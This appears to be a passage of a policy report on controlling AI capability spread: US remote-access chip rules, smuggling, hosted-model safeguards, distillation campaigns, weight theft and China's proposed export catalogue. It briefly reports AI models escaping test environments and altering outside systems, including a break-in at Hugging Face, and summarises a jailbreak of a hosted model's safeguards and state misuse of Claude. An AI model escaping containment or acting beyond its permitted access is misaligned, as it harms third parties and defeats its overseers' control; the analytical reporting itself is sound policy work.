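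The legal basis may not hold either. BIS had long advised that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, WilmerHale, treats the agency's earlier support for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign that it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The new rule gets round the difficulty by regulating the chips. When a data centre starts serving a restricted company on a large scale, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips, for which the operator needs a licence.

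BIS now says that the 2023 rule always required a licence for centres where a restricted company bought the chips or uses more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a court rejected them, years of rentals would have been lawful, though the new licence requirement might survive.

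### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Two Chinese publishers of open-weight models provide the first evidence of what happens when these controls tighten. Reuters reported on 26 November, in a story carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

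Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and neither company has confirmed them. GLM-5.5 was already late when the chip rule came into force, and the source attributed the delay to a control on hosted models. Any further delay from the chip rule is so far only a forecast. Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of overseas computing, but the rule allows licences, smaller rentals and, as written, the use of data centres in the United States.

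Developers also adapt. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. Reuters reported no independent confirmation of this claim.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he expects safeguards against distillation to have an effect sooner and limits on remote computing to have a major effect on flagship models. He says the two measures affect different stages of development. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, builds a model's general abilities and needs the large clusters that the chip rule restricts. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks, often with data from stronger models, so safeguards against distillation slow the smaller updates between flagships.

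The rule will affect some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Others use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. A recipient state that relies on Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi may therefore notice the effects sooner than one that relies on DeepSeek, but it can easily switch to DeepSeek.

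The previous section's invented example gives a rough sense of how much this could delay a recipient state. In it, Chinese companies' published weights contributed 0.50 to a total acquisition rate of 0.95 a year. If four Chinese developers contribute equally and two of them, Moonshot and Z.ai, release half as often, the total falls to 0.825 and the mean wait rises from 1.05 to 1.21 years, a delay of about two months. If all four released half as often, the delay would be about four and a half months. These figures assume that a state's chance of getting what it needs is proportional to the number of releases. They would be too high if companies made bigger improvements in each release, and too low if a shortage of chips made each release weaker.

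In the longer term, export controls could reduce American influence over Chinese AI. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs, and says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks the move to domestic chips could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If that move succeeds, the United States will lose much of its influence over what Chinese companies can publish, and recipient states may gain a second supplier of chips.

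### Smuggling and the governments of host states

Estimates of smuggling are rough. Epoch AI found a gap of more than $3 billion in customs records, but this covers only goods that took the Malaysian route and that China recorded on arrival. Chips that entered China undeclared would appear in neither country's records, so the true total is probably higher. China may well have gained more computing power through renting than through smuggling. Zakaria's figure of nearly a million H100-equivalents is about 1,300 times the new threshold.

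Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips while renting computing power seemed lawful. Now that large rentals need a licence, smuggled chips are worth more to buyers whom BIS refuses, so some of the demand for rented computing will probably move to smugglers. Customs officers in Malaysia, Thailand or whichever country the chips pass through next would have to handle the extra work.

Much of the activity takes place in a few countries. In the ChinaTalk discussion in January 2025, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said some of it served Chinese companies, either directly or through American cloud providers. The Business Times has since relayed a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated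 Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The United States has also alleged that Moonshot used servers in Thailand. That allegation fits Triolo's description of how the company works, but using servers abroad was not clearly illegal before November, so the seriousness of the allegation depends on how the chips got there and how much of the data centre Moonshot used.

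BIS can punish a seller who ignores the rules, but it has no police powers in Johor. Inspecting a data center there means entering the building, counting the chips, and comparing the tenants' contracts with what the machines are doing. American inspectors can do that only with the host government's consent. The host government can order an inspection under its own law, and its customs service is the one that sees servers leave the country.

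The new rule already relies on this cooperation. For the five countries with a licence requirement, BIS will weigh how effective the destination's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A government that polices its data centres should therefore find it easier to get chips for its companies. Under the rule, governments that "tolerate evasion" could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export system. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five, and may have to if the trade moves again, as it did to Southeast Asia when China was closed.

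Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The import figures would show whether chips had gone missing, provided that someone later checked that they were still in the building. Power figures are less useful for finding a forbidden tenant. A cluster of 758 H100s draws roughly one megawatt, which is hard to notice among other customers' use in a large centre, and electricity use does not show who is renting. Identifying the tenant requires ownership records, often from a third country, and inspectors who can trace a chain of shell companies.

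Host governments also have reasons to go slowly. Chinese tenants paid for much of the building boom, and by late November Asian data centres were sounding out American customers to replace them. The hourly price of a B300 had fallen by 7 per cent since the end of October. Four weeks of prices cannot show that the rule caused the fall, but an operator with empty racks will press its government for leniency. The United States can offset some of that pressure with easier licences, since the same governments want the next generation of chips. In return, at least in this rule, it asks them to watch their tenants and their ports. It does not ask for any commitment about how their own armed forces or intelligence services use AI, so a government could comply in full while running any published model on the chips it had bought.

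## Controls on models that stay on the developer's servers

The developer of a hosted model has much closer control than a chip seller, because every request passes through the developer's servers. It can refuse a country or a customer, monitor what people ask for, block a single answer, close an account or withdraw the model. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic's own reports. These cover the operations the company caught, so they can't be used to estimate how many it missed.

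### Refusing users and watching the rest

Anthropic blocks access to its Claude models from countries it does not serve, including China, but resellers sell access despite the block. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), these "transfer stations" open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then pass on their customers' requests. One station served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

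Stricter identity checks would stop some of this, but they wouldn't stop criminals from using somebody else's account. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole a company's API key (the code that lets its software use a hosted model) and used it in further attacks for about three weeks.

Monitoring does not depend on who the user claims to be. Developers run *classifiers*, smaller AI models that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic says its biological classifiers worked in the areas they were designed for. But they let through most of the work of two researchers in state-supported programmes who were studying or redesigning toxins, because the same work can lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic closed those accounts in May 2026, but on the grounds that the researchers were in countries it does not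 serve.

The company also checked 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that it can safely offer its most capable biological models only to users it has vetted. A recipient government could help with the vetting by confirming that a laboratory exists and what it does, but a government with a secret weapons programme would lie.

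### Two espionage campaigns

The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 shows that monitoring can catch users who have got past the other checks. The operators, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

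That happened in mid-September. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, closing the group's Claude accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations and the authorities. The group had already broken into a handful of organisations, where it collected passwords, created backdoors and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The evidence suggests the group had also handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Closing the accounts did not remove the backdoors, so the victims still had to find and remove the intruders.

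Spies from a recipient state have since worked in a similar way. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a state espionage group. The operators used Claude to run phishing campaigns, break into accounts and automatically rebuild their malware whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority.

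In both cases, Anthropic could end the group's use of Claude but had not prevented the first thefts. The group could return through a reseller or switch to another developer's model, where Anthropic would no longer see it.

### The American order of June 2026

A government can order a developer to use these controls. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreign users of two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models worldwide.

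Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

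The government learned of their report. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received the order in a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the order took effect immediately and applied even to the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the legal basis novel in two respects. The letter covered the model itself, whereas the diffusion rule's code for closed weights had covered only the files. It also treated a foreigner's use of the model over the internet as an export, contrary to the department's long-standing advice, which was still on its website. The letter relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and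 Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason for the order. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. One of these was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the letter did not cover. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the order did not delay anyone's access to those abilities.

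However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have worried about what else users could get out of Fable by similar means. The capability behind the safeguards was serious, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Access came back in stages:

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
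| 9–12 June | Public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models before release and to tell it quickly about serious ways round its safeguards.

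The episode shows that a source state can shut off a leading hosted model everywhere within hours. The government needed only a letter to one company, without new legislation or the consent of any other government. But the order, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says developers now need to consider checking their users' nationality. A developer with such checks could cut off foreigners alone, so the next order would have fewer drawbacks for Washington and be easier to keep in place.

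About 18 days is too short to test how long such a control could hold, because at Commey's baseline rate an adversary would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding a substitute in that time.

### What the order cost America's allies

Allied governments and businesses lost access without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, without any contractual remedy. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) reports that politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France called for European control over AI.

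The practical damage was probably small, because the models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older ones kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so dependence on foreign models is more of a future danger than a present one.

The more lasting damage is likely to come from how allies respond. A government that cannot count on American hosted models can turn to open-weight ones, often from China, which would leave the United States with less influence over it in the future.

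Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. A source state could ask for help in return, such as vetting users or closing down resellers. The June order gave allies a reason to want such a bargain, but also a reason to doubt that Washington would keep its side.

### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights on a server does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. The most valuable answers include the reasoning the model does before it replies, because they teach the copy how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Developers try to stop users from extracting this reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that forced Claude to write out its reasoning, then used the results to help train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of Qwen. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each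 with a different way of extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

The reported scale of distillation has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The September report put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million.

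The last two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. But if Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. That would mean the campaign accelerated after Anthropic discovered it.

It is much less clear how much the copying improved the Chinese models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, although the company could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation gave large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about either, and that the original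 model's safeguards do not carry over. If that holds generally, blocking dangerous questions does not stop others from copying a dangerous capability.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims and has asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible and to tighten controls on chips. Outsiders cannot check its counts without its records.

The Chinese government rejected a separate American accusation that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's technology, and said China's AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) of the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the charges an attempt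 to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common. The dispute is about false accounts and permission, and the companies had said little about either. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment, and the three companies named in February had not replied to Fox News.

Developers look for groups of accounts that share internet addresses or behave unlike ordinary customers. They close those accounts and make reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also share information about copying attempts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 per account. A copier can hide better by spreading its requests over more accounts, but it then has to obtain them. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts,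 Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

These defences seem to make copying harder without stopping it. One source partly blamed them for the reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which suggests they can hinder copying significantly. Restricting who may use a model has worked better so far. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, but this protection depends on keeping the model from almost everyone else too.

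### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once and can run it without the developer's knowledge. The size of the file is not much protection. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider, although a frontier laboratory should be better at noticing such a transfer.

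The best-known public assessment of laboratory security is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest might stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They judged that protecting weights against those states would need much more investment over several years.

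Anthropic's 2025 security standard had a similar limit. It covered attacks by criminals and most others, but not by state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Laboratories have had time to improve since then, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that they have. OpenAI's models carried it out after escaping a test environment that the company believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards. Nobody stole weights, but a company that misjudges which of its systems connect to the internet may also misjudge how an intruder could get in.

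A top intelligence service could therefore probably steal a model if it made one laboratory a priority, but few states have such a service. A successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record is a poor guide to how often models are stolen.

### Which recipient states could do either

Distillation takes accounts on the developer's service, engineers who can train a model, a moderately good model to start from and enough chips to improve it. Open-weight models provide the starting point, and improving one takes far fewer chips than training from scratch. A Gulf state with large data centres or a rich country with its own AI companies could probably do this. But such states can usually buy the original service, and a company caught copying could lose its access.

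Russia has a stronger motive, and its spies have already managed to use Claude. Iran and North Korea are less clear cases. Google reported that government-backed groups from both countries, as well as from Russia and China, used AI models in late 2025 to do technical research, choose targets and write phishing messages. These groups can therefore reach AI models, but collecting millions of answers and training on them is a much larger undertaking.

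Most recipient states do not need to distil American models themselves. If Alibaba publishes the weights of a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers, any government can download it, including one that has never opened a Claude account. Distilled models therefore reach recipient states mainly through China, and a recipient government's promise not to distil American models would do little to prevent this.

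A state's ability to steal a model depends more on the quality of its intelligence service than on its AI industry. Russia is the most plausible thief among the hostile recipients. Chip controls would still limit how much it could do with a stolen model. Sanctions or a threat of retaliation might deter a government that wants trade or chips from the United States, but Russia is already under heavy American sanctions.

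Recipient governments could do more about the resellers, which need payment accounts and servers that police can trace. According to Anthropic, much of this business is in China. If Beijing closed it down, the resellers could move to other countries, and those governments' cooperation would then matter as much as it already does for smuggled chips.

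## Decisions to publish or withhold model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every control it would have if it only hosted the model, and its government can no longer order it to use those controls. Chinese companies now make most of these decisions. Graham Webster of Stanford University wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories supply practically all the up-to-date open-weight language models. A handful of companies in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shenzhen therefore largely decide when other states can get each new level of capability without anyone's permission.

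### What publication does

Once a company has uploaded weights to a site such as Hugging Face, anyone can copy them, share them or upload a modified version. The company has no list of who holds copies, and those copies keep working even if it deletes its own page. Webster thinks that if Beijing restricted a model after its release, companies might remove it from their main pages as a formality.

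A developer that publishes its weights also stops seeing what users do. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warns that American developers cannot tell when or how a foreign military uses weights on its own computers. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It said that if it had published those weights, the hackers could have run the models without going through the company. NTIA added that these groups had used closed models even though open ones existed. Losing sight of users therefore matters most once published models are good enough for such groups to switch to them.

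Publication also weakens the safeguards that a developer trains into a model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that people can sometimes remove them in minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, although MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by training it further for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

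The remaining control is the licence, the terms a publisher attaches to the file. Özcan and colleagues consider most such terms hard to enforce, citing allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban. A company can sue another company that breaks its terms, but it has no realistic way to sue a foreign army.

### Meta

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence. Almost anyone could use the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and an attached policy forbade military use. In an open letter a year later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little revenue by publishing them, and that he did not want its products to depend on a competitor's closed system.

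Others also learned how to build models from the releases. The Center for a New American Security told the NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had applied Llama's architecture and training process to their own models and reached similar performance. Restricting later versions of Llama would not have removed that knowledge.

Meta became more cautious after publishing Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the model fell short of expectations, and Meta published no assessment of it against the company's own safety framework. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 the company replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model, according to Axios.

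Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available through a paid interface on 9 July. On 5 August it disclosed that the model had escaped from a cybersecurity test, which an outside contractor had set up wrongly, and had altered another company's internal systems. Five days later, according to the *Hindustan Times*, Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. It also planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

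MacCarthy objects that planning to publish version 1.2 does not justify testing it less strictly than version 1.1. Zuckerberg's commercial argument from 2024 for publishing weights no longer fully applies, because a company that sells access to its best model loses customers when it gives the weights away. Meta now seems to decide model by model whether to publish, and a recipient state that built its systems on Llama cannot assume that Llama's successors will be free to download.

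### Alibaba and DeepSeek

Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows nearly any use, including military use. But it offered Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from January 2025, only through its own cloud service, so Webster overstates the change in describing Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed in early 2026 as the first of its kind. The 2026 decision did attract attention as a possible sign that Beijing wanted fewer open releases.

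Webster concluded that company strategy was the more likely explanation, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all kept publishing their model weights. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, which earns more when customers have to rent a model.

In November 2026 Alibaba again introduced a flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Ding and Anderson list this among several moves by Chinese developers that followed a government proposal to control exports of AI technology. The proposal may have contributed, but Alibaba would probably have withheld the weights anyway, since it was already withholding its best model months earlier. States that relied on Qwen keep every version they have already downloaded. They can rent the new flagship from Alibaba, which sets the terms and can see what they do with it.

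DeepSeek has been more consistent. It published V3 in December 2024 under a licence that, like Llama's, forbade military use. A month later it published R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, under the MIT licence, which requires little more than a copyright notice. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the approach in a Chinese interview in 2024, saying that a closed model gives its owner only a temporary lead and that publishing attracts talented people. In April 2026 DeepSeek published V4, soon after Alibaba withheld its own best model.

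These different choices limit what any one company can achieve by withholding a model. When Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship model, a government that wanted to run a strong Chinese model on its own servers could still use DeepSeek V4. Özcan and colleagues make the same complaint about safety standards, because one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after very little testing.

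### Moonshot, Tencent and reduced cyber functions

A developer who does not want to withhold a model entirely can remove its most dangerous abilities before release. One reason to do so is that Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. It did not attack any outside system, but the researchers said the test showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to a new architecture and denied that it came from distillation.

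Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber functions of the next version, K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same with Hy4, which it released in November 2026. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. With GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai instead gave defenders a short head start by carrying out security reviews and telling organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights.

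How long the reductions last depends on how the developer makes them. Trained refusals are easy to undo, because the model still has the ability. If the developer leaves material on attacks out of the training data, anyone who wants to restore the ability has to train the model on it, which takes data and expertise. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving the material out was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". A model that is very good at programming will probably still find some flaws, since finding them partly depends on understanding code.

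An intelligence service with good engineers could restore much of what Moonshot or Tencent removed. The reductions should work better against criminals, who mostly use models without modifying them, and against states that have computers but few specialists.

### American policy on open weights

The American government has so far not restricted the publication of weights. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that point, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act later. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further. It left the decision to each developer but encouraged American companies to publish models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on them.

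The administration began reviewing the most capable models for security risks in 2026. The review is voluntary, although MacCarthy points out that a company that does not cooperate risks export controls. He says it apparently excludes open-weight models. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, and Nvidia and a newly formed lobby group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against the restrictions. MacCarthy thinks they were right to oppose a ban on open models but went too far, because their campaign also helped to free those models from safety checks.

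American measures against individual Chinese developers do not restrict access to their published models either. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American suppliers may not send goods or technology without a licence. The department said that Z.ai's research supported China's military modernisation. The listing makes it harder for the company to buy American chips, but it does not stop anyone from downloading its models. Eighteen months after the listing, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was by some measures the best open-weight model in the world.

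The department has been reluctant to add many more companies. In June 2026 it held off listing more than a hundred Chinese firms, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. That month the Pentagon did add Alibaba and Baidu to its own list of companies that it believes support China's armed forces, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a Japanese trade-security briefing. That list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not require Alibaba, or a foreign ministry that uses Qwen, to get the Pentagon's permission.

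### China's Announcement 48

China has gone further than the United States in proposing to control weights. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the 23 and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

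**The three thresholds.** The licence requirement covers the core technology of a large model, meaning its weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture and methods for training and running it efficiently. It applies if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
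- It ranks among the world's ten best at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as in the American diffusion rule's code for closed weights. No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached it. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, because Chinese companies are short of chips. American chip controls are therefore helping to keep Chinese models from meeting the first condition in China's own weight control.

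Four recent Chinese models have at least 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Parameter count captures Chinese models better than training operations do, because many of them use a "mixture of experts" design. Such a model uses only a small part of its parameters for any given piece of text, so training it takes fewer operations than its size suggests.

The ranking condition is by far the vaguest. It counts results from "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, at home and abroad, on overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft does not name any ranking bodies, and rankings often disagree. A model could apparently qualify by coming tenth on a single list, so a mediocre model might need a licence just because it is widely used.

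Some other AI entries in the draft depend on what a model can do or how a company trained it. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that generates malicious code and changes it automatically to escape detection, if the technology meets the specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted searches for software flaws, which defenders also use, would need a licence above certain benchmarks.

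A model trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law, could not leave the country, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence to leave. The licence rule has exceptions, for instance when important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions.

Since 16 October, exporters of any of the 40 technologies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting, and they must keep doing so until the final catalogue takes effect. The requirement also covers exports already under way on that date. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an American law firm's summary, lists four activities that require registration: selling the technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and anything else the ministry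 specifies.

That list does not clearly cover publishing weights. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. In its published answers, the ministry leaves companies to judge for themselves whether they need to register. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces those answers in full.

The ministry learns from registration who is exporting what, and ChinaTalk believes that officials want this information before they decide what to license. Registration does not require official approval. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported that on 22 October, within six days of the requirement's announcement, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. No DeepSeek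 model has 2 trillion parameters, so the company may have registered because it thought it met the ranking condition, or simply to be careful.

**Exceptions and automatic licences.** Technology that is already public through open release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. A new open release would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as approval on filing. How the proposal would treat a controlled model depends mainly on the way in which it reaches foreign users:

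| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Hosted in China and used through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a phone or other local device | Outside the controls, though the ministry has not defined the term fully |
| Weights or design files handed to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| Deployed in the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
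| Weights newly published for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |

As drafted, the control is strictest where the recipient is known and easiest to check, which gives companies an odd incentive to publish weights rather than share them privately. A Chinese company that wants to give one Indonesian bank a private copy of a large model would need an ordinary licence, and officials could ask who the customer is and what it will do with the model. If the company published the same weights for everyone, including the bank, it would only have to file.

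In the proposal, China also promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that it promotes, when the exports serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Beijing could therefore use export licences to reward governments for joining, much as Washington uses chip licences to reward governments that police their data centres.

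### How far the rule would bind the next releases

The consultation ended on 15 November, but a law firm's note of 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still describes the proposal as a draft. Until the ministries publish a final catalogue, a Chinese company can release a model of any size after registering, unless the existing catalogue already restricts it. ChinaTalk sees a reason for companies to release weights soon, since the rule would not cover weights made public before it takes effect.

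Z.ai may miss that opportunity, because its delayed GLM-5.5 is well above the size threshold and may not appear until 2027. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Meituan already have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to pass 2 trillion. A company could keep a model just below the threshold, but a model good enough to be worth that effort would probably appear in some top-ten ranking. So if the text stays as it is, nearly all of the next generation of leading Chinese models will need a licence.

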